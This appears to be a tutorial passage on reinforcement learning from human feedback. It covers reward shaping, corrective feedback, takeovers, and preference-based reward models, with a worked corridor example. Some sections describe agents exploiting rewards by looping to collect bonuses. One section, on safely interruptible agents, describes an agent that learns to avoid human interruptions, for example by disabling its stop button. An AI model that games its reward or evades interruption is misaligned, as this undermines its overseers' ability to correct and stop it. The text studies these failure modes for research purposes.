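Adding bonuses to a reward was known to be risky long before TAMER. *Reward shaping* is the usual name for this technique. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who gave a simulated cyclist bonuses for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the bonuses repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them:

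$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ, the *potential*, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the task never ends, the term with γᵀ shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the designer makes that term zero by setting the potential of every end state to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so no policy gains an advantage over another by going in circles. Without the condition on end states, a pit could have a potential of 10 and the goal 0, and the agent would get a bonus for falling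 into the pit.

In the corridor with γ = 1, a designer could use the optimal state values as the potential, which gives −3, −2 and −1 for the three cells and 0 for the goal. A move right then earns a bonus of +1, a move left −1, and a bump against the wall 0. Adding these bonuses to the reward of −1 per move gives the agent 0 for moving right, −2 for moving left and −1 for the bump. These totals are the optimal advantages, so even a myopic agent would walk straight to the goal. A designer rarely knows the optimal values, so Ng and colleagues suggest building potentials from rough guides such as the distance to the goal.

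They also proved that any other bonus that depends on the transition can change the best policy in some MDP, so no other form is safe unless the designer knows more about the MDP. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potential as its values. A poorly chosen potential can still slow learning, because the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same.

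### Why human feedback lacks this form

With γ = 1, potential-based bonuses add up to zero around any loop, but the corridor trainer's presses for a step left and a step right add up to +0.5. If the trainer had pressed −1 for each step left and nothing for the bump, the presses would have matched the bonuses above. But trainers tend to give more praise than criticism, so many loops will have positive totals. A potential also depends only on states, so it can't represent a preference between two actions that lead to the same place, and a fixed potential can't represent feedback that changes as the agent improves.

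Raw feedback can therefore change the task. In the corridor with γ = 1, going round the loop lowers the coded reward by 2 and adds 0.5β in feedback, so an agent that learns from the mixed reward prefers looping to reaching the goal once β is above 4. Since a press has no natural unit, the designer can't know beforehand which values of β are safe.

Knox and Stone tried turning the human reward model into a potential by giving each state the highest feedback predicted for any action there. In the corridor, every cell gets +1, so the potential doesn't help the agent choose between them. This method also had the least influence of any in their experiments. They concluded that trainers mostly convey which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. However, the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states.

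In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential function from any kind of advice and claimed that this would not change the best policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Behboudian and colleagues later refuted this claim and found that a corrected version lost much of the benefit. Their replacement method leaves the reward unchanged, uses the advice only to choose actions, and gradually reduces the advice's weight to zero.

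Fading also works for feedback in the reward, because it eventually leaves the agent with only the coded reward. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves 13 per cent of it after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. The agent must still unlearn whatever the earlier praise added to its values. If the weight on a potential-based bonus changes from w to w′ between two steps, the bonus must be γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), or the terms no longer cancel.

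### Eight combinations in Mountain Car

The 2010 study tested the five methods in the table, the potential, and two others. One of these gave the learner the model's prediction as an extra feature, and the other added "do what TAMER would do" to the list of actions. Knox and Stone used the human reward models of two of the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents, the best trainer and a middling one. They ran each combination at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run.

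Action biasing earned the most coded reward over the whole run with both models, and control sharing came next. With the best trainer's model, only these two earned more than a TAMER agent that followed the model alone. Adding feedback to the reward with a fading weight also beat plain Sarsa(λ) with both models. The extra feature made learning worse.

The gains were in performance as well as learning speed. Even with 1,000 episodes instead of 500, plain Sarsa(λ) still took 99 to 103 steps per episode at the end, depending on its starting values. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes were still ahead of it.

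Starting values also affected how well the guidance worked. Plain Sarsa(λ) did best when all action values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. With guidance, starting at 0 was counterproductive because the agent tried the actions the trainer favoured, their values fell, and the untried actions then looked better. Almost every combination did better when values started at about −120, so that the values of good actions could rise.

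Knox and Stone tried four to six weights for each method and reported its results at the best one, which a designer would not know in advance. The methods differed both in where the feedback entered and in whether its weight faded. The weight faded in all three methods above but in none of the four worst, so fading could explain much of the three methods' success.

### Steering actions works better than changing values

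In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) compared the four most successful methods again over a wide range of weights. They added a second task, Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for each step the pole stays up. One of the two authors trained the human reward model for Cart Pole. To count as fully successful, a method had to beat both Sarsa(λ) and TAMER, over the whole run and at its end.

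| Method | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Adding to current values | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, but TAMER only at the end | Full success, but significantly worse than the two above |
| Adding to the reward | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, but TAMER only at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) |

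Action biasing and control sharing were also less sensitive to the choice of weight than adding feedback to the reward. All three methods used a fading weight this time, so fading cannot explain the difference. Knox and Stone concluded that methods do better the more directly they affect the choice of action, and worse the more they alter the value update. They point out that researchers usually propose reward shaping to guide exploration. Action biasing guides exploration without distorting what the agent learns from it.

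The answer is clear for these two tasks, but it rests on only three human reward models and one learning algorithm, and both tasks are small.

The same paper let a trainer step in while the agent was already learning. A weight that simply fades with time doesn't suit this case, because the trainer may arrive late and teach only part of the task. Knox and Stone therefore kept a record of where the trainer had recently been active, and set

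$$\beta = c\,\frac{e\cdot f}{\lVert f\rVert_1}$$

where f lists the features of the current situation, e records how recently the trainer taught the agent when each feature was active, and c is the largest weight allowed. If each corridor cell is one feature, the weight in cell 3 is c times the record for cell 3. Each step of training there adds 0.2 to the record, up to a maximum of 1, so five steps give the trainer full influence in cell 3 and none in cell 1. The record decays when nobody is training.

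Both action biasing and control sharing outperformed Sarsa(λ) with this rule. In Cart Pole, even the weakest condition earned almost twice as much reward. But each condition had only three runs, and one author did all the training, so Knox and Stone don't claim statistical significance.

### GUIDE: adding ratings to the reward

Despite these results, the best-known recent system adds feedback to the reward. In *GUIDE*, the trainer gives the continuous ratings by hovering a mouse over a scale. The program shifts the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then adds them to the coded reward:

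$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{coded}}$$

There is no fading weight, and the discount factor is 0.99. The trainer supplies the ratings for ten minutes, and the learned model supplies them for another ten.

Fifty adults with no prior knowledge of the tasks or algorithms trained agents on a version of Bowling and two maze tasks. In Find Treasure, the agent searched a maze it could only partly see, and in Hide-and-Seek it chased another agent through a maze. Both maze tasks gave +10 for success and −1 for each step. All the methods performed similarly in Bowling. In the mazes, agents trained with feedback succeeded up to 30 per cent more often than agents using the same algorithm without it, and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, they also beat an improved Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

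The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't show that treating feedback as reward is the better interpretation, because the GUIDE agents received the coded reward as well as human feedback, while the Deep TAMER agents received only the feedback. The GUIDE paper also doesn't compare its method with action biasing.

The scale of the rewards may explain why the agents did not circle to collect praise. Ratings ran from −1 to +1, so if they were added to the existing reward without rescaling, even a perfect rating only cancelled the −1 for each step, and no loop could earn a positive total. Praise could still change the task, because if every step earned a perfect rating, wandering would reduce an agent's return only by delaying the discounted +10. In a task without a penalty for each step, the same ratings could give a loop a positive total.

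The agents' performance also depended on who trained them. Before the experiment, participants took six tests of skills such as mental rotation and reaction time, and the 15 highest scorers trained better agents than the group as a whole.

### Pref-GUIDE: comparing ratings that are close in time

*Pref-GUIDE* examined the recordings from GUIDE for signs that people's rating standards drifted. The same person often gave very different ratings to similar-looking behaviour at least 100 steps apart. Either changing standards or inattention would explain this.

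Shifting standards can mislead a model that predicts ratings, as the corridor example shows. Suppose the trainer at first rates moves left at 0.3 and moves right at 0.8, and the agent goes left nine times out of ten. Later the trainer becomes stricter and rates left at −0.5 and right at 0.1, while the agent goes right nine times out of ten. Over ten moves from each period, left averages 0.22 and right averages 0.17. A model fit to these averages predicts a higher rating for left, although the trainer always preferred right.

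Pref-GUIDE therefore compares ratings only within the same five-second window. Each window has ten ratings, which give 45 pairs. Two ratings count as equal if they differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. Pref-GUIDE then fits a reward model to these comparisons and uses the model to continue training after the person has left, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes.

This method worked better than GUIDE's model in all three tasks with feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on the tests. It did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure with feedback from all 50 people. Removing the short windows or the margin for ties made the agents perform worse, which supports the idea that people are more consistent over a few seconds than over a session.

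A second version has the models of all 50 people vote on each pair and uses the level of agreement as the label. It gave the best results in every task, with either group of trainers. In both mazes it also beat a detailed reward written by experts, which GUIDE's designers had treated as an upper limit. But each maze task required ten minutes of feedback from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours.

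### When the coded reward is wrong

So far, the coded reward has defined success. Knox and Stone state that in all their combinations, human feedback guides the agent but does not set its objective. However, a programmer can leave something out of the coded reward.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 and should fetch a parcel from cell 1 before going to the goal. The state records whether it has the parcel, but the programmer forgot to reward fetching it. Going straight to the goal returns −2, and fetching the parcel first returns −4. The trainer notices the problem and praises the agent for going left. With action biasing and a fading weight, the agent fetches the parcel at first, then stops as the trainer's influence disappears. A potential-based bonus wouldn't help either, because it also preserves the coded reward's optimal policy, which is to go straight to the goal.

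Feedback that stays in the reward can correct the programmer's mistake if it adds more than 2 to the detour's value. But if feedback is weighted heavily enough to do that, mistaken praise of the same size from the trainer could also make the agent take a useless two-step detour.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between replacing the reward with human feedback, as TAMER does, and using feedback to guide the policy while leaving the reward unchanged, as action biasing does. In the first case the trainer defines the task, and in the second the programmer does. The distinction is less clear for COACH, which the survey counts as guidance even though a COACH agent may have no reward besides the feedback. Adding feedback to the reward falls between the two approaches, and the weight given to the feedback determines whether the trainer or the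 programmer prevails when they disagree.

Some methods adjust the weight automatically by measuring whether the feedback helps the agent earn more coded reward. They can filter out a bad trainer's feedback, but they would also reject the praise for fetching the parcel, because following it lowers the coded return. The experiments with TAMER+RL, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE also measured performance on the coded task, so they show that feedback can help an agent reach a correctly specified goal, but not that it can repair a misspecified one.

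## Corrections that replace the agent's action

Instead of praising or scolding an action, a trainer can correct it in one of four main ways:

| Correction | What the agent can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right action | What the trainer would do in this state | How much worse the agent's own choice was |
| Nudging the action ("more to the left") | The direction of a better action | How far to go in that direction |
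| Pushing the robot | A path the person likes better than the planned one | Which property of the path the person cares about |
| Taking over control | That something was going wrong, and one way to carry on | Which earlier step caused the trouble |

In the corridor, the agent has only two moves, so a nudge to the right amounts to naming the action. When actions vary by degree, as with a steering angle, a nudge gives the direction of the change but not the exact action. A person who takes over also changes what happens next, which can distort the agent's estimates of the value of its own actions.

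### Naming the right action: DAgger

The simplest way to learn from an expert is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning on recordings of the expert doing the task. But the expert rarely visits the states that a learner reaches by mistake. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) calls this mismatch covariate shift. In the corridor, a demonstration that starts in cell 2 never shows cell 1, so an agent that slips left from cell 2 has no example to follow.

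Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *RLIF* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers once it does. On average, it loses about 5 steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the agent make its mistakes during training. The agent runs its current policy, and the expert says what they would have done in each state it visited. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats. With this method, the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the agent above loses two steps to each slip before recovering, it loses 0.2 steps in the shorter task and 0.4 in the longer one.

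It is awkward for a person to name the right action for a moving car or robot that they aren't steering. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person watches and takes over when they see a problem, and the algorithm adds only the person's actions during takeovers to the data. Both DAgger and HG-DAgger assume that the expert acts almost perfectly, and neither gives the agent a way to outperform the expert.

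### Nudges: a direction without an amount

Celemin and colleagues designed Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH) for trainers who can see that an action is wrong but can't say exactly what it should have been. It is different from the COACH algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. The trainer's signal h is +1 or −1 for the direction of the correction, or 0 for no correction. The designer chooses a fixed size e, and the algorithm treats h·e as the error in the action.

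Since the trainer gives no amount, the algorithm infers one from how consistent the nudges are. It keeps a prediction H of the trainer's signal in each state. For a single state, each nudge changes the prediction and then the action:

$$H \leftarrow H + \beta\,(h - H), \qquad a \leftarrow a + |H|\,h\,e$$

Suppose a car steers straight ahead, with β = 0.5, e = 10 degrees and H = 0. A nudge to the right raises H to 0.5 and turns the steering 5 degrees. A second raises H to 0.75 and adds 7.5 degrees. The trainer finds this slightly too much and nudges left, which brings H to −0.125 and takes back only 1.25 degrees. Repeated nudges in one direction produce large changes, while a reversal produces a small one, which is useful because a reversal suggests that the action is nearly right.

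A later version for camera images replaces the prediction with a memory of past corrections. It stores each correction as a target action, the action taken plus h·e, and later trains the network on these targets again. But a correction gives only the direction of the change, so the target may not be the right action. If the car steered straight when it should have turned 30 degrees, and e is 10 degrees, the stored target is 10 degrees. Once the car has learned to turn 25 degrees, training on that target again pulls it back toward 10. The memory has a maximum size, so the oldest targets eventually drop out.

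*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by predicting the nudge from both the state and the action. The program adjusts a proposed action, predicts the next nudge for the adjusted action, and repeats this until the changes become small. It guided a reinforcement learner's exploration in two simulated tasks. For the same speed-up, the learner needed about a fifth as many labels as with good-or-bad feedback in billiards, and just over a tenth as many in steering a four-legged robot. However, the labels in these comparisons came from programs that could already do the tasks and always nudged in the right direction.

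### Pushing a robot that has the wrong objective

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down. Most robots yield to the push and then return to their planned path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong objective. The method scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the table, and the robot plans the path that scores highest under its current weights θ.

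When someone pushes, the program bends the planned path smoothly around the push and takes the result as the path the person wants. It then compares the features Φ of the two paths:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\text{bent path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\bigr)$$

The robot replans with the new weights, so one push can affect the rest of the task. If the person pushes the cup closer to one table, the robot will also carry it closer to a second table further on.

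People rarely push a heavy arm in exactly the direction they intend. Suppose the bent path scores 0.4 higher on closeness to the table and, by accident, 0.1 higher on closeness to the person. With α = 1, the robot adds these amounts to the two features' weights, then moves towards the person until they push it away. Losey and colleagues therefore also tried changing only the weight of the feature the push affected most. In simulations with a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves, this reduced the number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, both rules worked equally well.

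When each push changes only one weight, someone who wants the cup both lower and further away has to push at least twice. The rule also changes the wrong weight if the push accidentally affects another feature more than the intended one. Neither rule can learn about something missing from the designer's list of features. If the list doesn't include the laptop on the table, a push away from the laptop changes some other weight.

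In a study by Losey and colleagues with ten people and a real robot arm, participants spent less time and effort correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that only yielded to them. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for, so the study did not test whether the robot could discover participants' own preferences.

### How a rescue makes a risk look safe

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that yields 1 and a risky one that either yields +5 or ends in a fall worth −10, with equal chance. The risky action is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−10) = −2.5, so the agent should choose the safe one. But during training, a person steps in before every fall, which makes the outcome 0. In training, the risky action therefore averages ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, and the agent learns to choose it.

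The estimate is correct while the person is there but becomes wrong when they leave and the agent begins to fall. The risky action looks better than the safe one once the person prevents more than 70 per cent of falls.

A designer could subtract a penalty c from the agent's reward for each rescue. The risky action is then worth 2.5 − c/2, which is less than the safe action's value of 1 if c is above 3. A penalty of 4 gives 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe action. But this estimate is still 3 too high, and if the safe action were worth −1, the agent would wrongly choose the risky one. Only a penalty of 10, the full amount of reward lost in a fall, gives the true value. The designer may have no data on that loss, because the person has prevented the falls.

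### When the agent can rescue itself

Now suppose the agent stumbles before it falls and can either grab a rail, for a reward of 0, or do nothing, for a reward of −10. The person rescues it by making it grab the rail. Since the agent can do this itself, the rescue also shows it what to do.

Q-learning can use this demonstration because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy from actions that someone else chose. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards

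$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where a is the action that actually took place and s′ is the new state. The maximum covers every action the agent could take next, whatever the person then makes it do. The agent learns that grabbing the rail is worth 0 and that the risky action is therefore worth 2.5. This estimate is correct, because the agent can now grab the rail when it is alone.

This works only if the agent gets enough experience of the alternatives. If the person intervenes at every stumble, the agent never updates its initial value for doing nothing. If that value is above 0, the agent will do nothing when it is alone, and fall. The method also fails if the person catches the robot with a harness that the robot can't operate. The agent then has no action that would reproduce the rescue, and its estimate of 2.5 is wrong even with an off-policy algorithm.

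An agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling its stop button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

The corridor shows why the two algorithms differ. Suppose a side passage leads from cell 2 to the goal in three steps, and a person makes the agent move left half the time it is in cell 3. With γ = 1, Q-learning values moving right from cell 2 at −2, because from cell 3 the best next move reaches the goal. It therefore prefers the direct route to the side passage, which is worth −3. Sarsa uses the next action that actually takes place, including the person's. If the agent keeps moving right from cell 2, Sarsa's value q for that move satisfies

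$$q = -1 + \tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(-1 + q)$$

so q is −4. The agent then takes the side passage and avoids the cell where the person interrupts it.

The proof describes what the agent learns in the long run. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the chance of an interruption may rise towards 1 as long as the agent can still explore enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) states that the result applies when the person overrides the agent's action, and that policy gradient methods have the same weakness as Sarsa.

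### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car should already have avoided the situation, and the braking isn't an example of how to drive well. Luo and colleagues based RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) on this idea. The algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers. The person's own actions don't have to be good, and nobody has to write a reward for the task.

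The penalty can also affect earlier steps through the discounted return. If a mistake makes a takeover unavoidable three steps later, the agent learns to avoid that mistake. But if a good move could still have prevented the takeover after the mistake, the agent learns to correct the later step instead.

For their simulations, Luo and colleagues built experts that used one policy for acting and a separate value function for deciding when to intervene. The expert usually took over if its own action scored higher than the agent's by some margin. These are the results with the least skilled experts, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score:

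| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The agents far outperformed the experts' actions, but the value function used to time the takeovers could be much better than the policy that carried them out. The agents could therefore learn from the timing, and they did worse when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate. Similarly, if people intervene as the model assumes, the theoretical upper bound on RLIF's shortfall depends on whichever is better, the expert's actions or the policy behind their judgement, whereas DAgger's bound depends on the actions alone.

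Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100 per cent success in about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success.

In the rescue example, RLIF would correctly choose the safe action, which never leads to a takeover. If the prize for the risky action were 50 instead of 5, that action would be worth 20, but RLIF would still avoid it. The penalty doesn't depend on how much success is worth, unless the person considers that when deciding whether to step in.

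### HIL-SERL: takeovers combined with a task reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, kept the task reward and used human takeovers as extra data. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns from camera images and gets a positive reward only when an image classifier detects that the task is complete. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A person then watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to fail.

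The system keeps one data store for demonstrations and another for the robot's experience. It adds the person's actions to both stores but the robot's own actions only to the second. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the person's actions make up a larger share of the training data than of the robot's experience.

The robots learned tasks such as inserting computer memory, assembling a shelf and threading a timing belt around pulleys. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial, while imitation learning, mostly HG-DAgger with a similar amount of human help, averaged 49.7 per cent. HIL-SERL was also faster, at 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6. A version without corrections got 200 demonstrations instead:

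| Task | Imitation learning | HIL-SERL without corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections accounted for the difference in performance on the two tasks that required precise adjustments. The gap between HIL-SERL and imitation learning is harder to attribute to how HIL-SERL uses corrections, because HIL-SERL also had a task reward.

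Although HIL-SERL learns off-policy, Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success. Early in training, these make the system overestimate values and can make learning unstable. A likely reason is that the neural network's training data for those states contains only the person's successful actions, and the network assigns similar values to actions the robot hasn't tried. The inflated values then spread to the mistakes that came before the takeover. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee concerns the long run, and a robot that trains for two hours may not train long enough for it to apply.

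### When people step in, and how well they correct

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested the assumptions behind these methods with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not the person stepped in. Progress over the preceding steps predicted interventions better, because people tended to step in after the robot had stalled or lost progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the instructions may explain part of the result.

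The rule based on progress predicted takeovers poorly. It flagged 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5 per cent of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the latest action did worse, flagging 45 per cent of those moments, with 11 per cent of its alarms correct.

RLIF can penalize a correct move when the trainer takes over after a stall. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 2 and moves left, right, left, right. It is back in cell 2, and the impatient trainer takes over. RLIF gives the −1 to the last move, right from cell 1, although that move was correct. The best policy still has the highest return, because the trainer would not interrupt an agent that walked straight to the goal, but the penalty for a single move depends on the moves before it.

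The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the time the task would take after a person's action by the time it would take after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations. Nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. People may do worse in takeovers because they start from the awkward positions the robot has reached. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, so strict imitation is a bad idea.

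*UniIntervene* (2026) automates some of these decisions. A program tracks the recent trend in the robot's estimated value. When the trend looks bad, the program overrides the robot's action and steers it towards a state with a high estimated value. People handle the cases the program can't resolve. The method relies on accurate value estimates, which rescues can distort.

### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

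Teegavarapu and colleagues' algorithm, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the person's actions during a takeover, so that the robot tries similar actions without copying them exactly. A simple bonus would teach the robot to get into trouble, as in the rescue example, because it would also raise the value of the actions that led to the takeover. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.5, the robot's last action before the takeover would gain 0.45 and the one before it about 0.41.

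Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. In a state where the person acts and the bonus is b, the algorithm moves them towards these targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \to r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \to r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The robot chooses actions with the second estimate, but only the first passes values back to earlier steps. The bonus therefore stays with the person's actions. In simulation, performance held steady for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single estimate failed at the higher values.

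In a test with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL beat five alternatives, and both RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts, while the best alternative never succeeded.

The two estimates stop the bonus from spreading, but the task reward that a rescue makes possible still spreads. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with a method called PACT. A model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed. PACT looks for a drop in progress before each takeover and treats the steps around it as the likely mistake. If the value estimates rank the robot's proposed action above the person's at the moment of the takeover,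 PACT subtracts up to the full difference from the targets for those steps, with the largest reduction at the end. For example, if the estimates are 0.6 for the robot's action and 0.5 for the person's, the target falls by 0.1 for the last suspect step and by only 0.005 for the first.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent. But PACT subtracts nothing if the agent's value estimates already rank the person's action higher. In the rescue example, an agent that already ranks grabbing the rail above doing nothing would still value the risky action at 2.5, which is correct only if the agent can grab the rail rather than depending on a harness.

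Liu and colleagues also compared value estimates for the suspect steps with the return that followed. In all five tasks, HIL-SERL's estimates were above the return, by 0.019 to 0.114, and PACT's were below it, by 0.042 to 0.152. However, the comparison used only successful runs in which a human took over, so the return already includes the benefit of the human's help. An estimate of what the robot could achieve alone should often be lower, so the comparison can't show whether PACT corrects too little or too much. PACT's higher success rate is better evidence that the correction helps.

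## Preferences between behaviours, and what is learned from them

Taking over from a robot takes skill, and rating each of its actions takes constant attention. Choosing the better of two short recordings is often easier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained deep neural networks from such choices. Their method repeats four steps while the agent learns:

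1. The program cuts short clips, or *segments*, out of the agent's recorded behaviour.
2. A person watches two segments and picks the better one, or marks them as equally good.
3. The program fits a reward function to all the choices so far.
4. The agent learns from that reward function with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

To save the person's time, the program trains several reward models and shows the person the pairs on which their predictions differ most. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the amount of feedback can be as little as 1 per cent of the number of the agent's actions. That can still be a lot of work. Poole and Lee note that Atari games required about 5,500 comparisons, and they describe the results with human judges as mixed.

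The two segments usually start in different states, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the agent to a chosen state. This makes a person's choice between them harder to interpret. One segment may look better because the agent acted better or because it started in a better state.

### From choices to a reward function

To infer rewards from choices, an algorithm needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare *partial returns*, where the partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it. If R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns of two segments, the probability that a person prefers the first is

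$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Under this model, the probability that a person prefers one segment to another is the logistic function of the difference between their partial returns. The probability is 50 per cent when the partial returns are equal, 82 per cent when the first segment leads by 1.5, and 98 per cent when it leads by 4. People therefore make mistakes under this model, but mostly when the partial returns are close.

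The program looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. It does this by minimising a loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(\text{the segment the person chose})$$

If the current reward function gives the first segment an 82 per cent chance of being chosen and the person chooses it, the comparison adds 0.20 to the loss. If they choose the other segment, it adds 1.71. If the reward function rates all segments equally, every comparison adds 0.69. When the person calls the segments equal, the comparison adds the average of the losses for the two choices.

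### What the choices leave open in the corridor

Suppose the program shows the corridor trainer many pairs of single moves, one to the right and one to the left, and the trainer picks the move to the right 82 per cent of the time. The fitted reward for moving right is then 1.5 higher than for moving left. The choices determine only this difference. If the reward for moving right is c, the reward for moving left is c − 1.5, and every value of c gives the same loss.

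An agent that plans ahead without discounting (γ = 1) behaves differently depending on c:

| c | Reward for right | Reward for left | One step left and back | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2.5 | −3.5 | enters the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | enters the goal |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | loops for ever |

A step left and back earns 2c − 1.5, so the loop is a positive circuit when c is above 0.75. It was also a positive circuit with the trainer's presses of +1 and −0.5, which are the rewards in the last row. An agent that takes the action with the higher fitted reward moves right for any value of c.

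Using longer segments does not solve the problem if both have the same length. Adding c to every reward adds the same total to both partial returns, so their difference does not change. The constant does no harm if every episode has the same length, just as surplus praise does no harm in a continuing task, and Christiano and colleagues did give their tasks a fixed length.

### Equal rewards, unequal decisions

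In one segment, the corridor agent starts in cell 1 and moves right twice. In another, it starts in cell 3 and moves left twice. Every move has a true reward of −1, so both partial returns are −2. A trainer who compares partial returns would have to choose between the segments at random, but most people would surely prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a pair like this to argue that people judge segments by *regret*. The regret of a segment is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, which is the negated sum of its optimal advantages:

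$$\text{regret} = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The two moves right have a regret of 0. Each of the two moves left has an optimal advantage of −2, so together they have a regret of 4. The regret model keeps the logistic formula but replaces the difference in partial return with the difference in regret, so it predicts that the trainer will pick the moves to the right 98 per cent of the time.

If actions have no random effects, the same quantity can be written as

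$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl(\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr)$$

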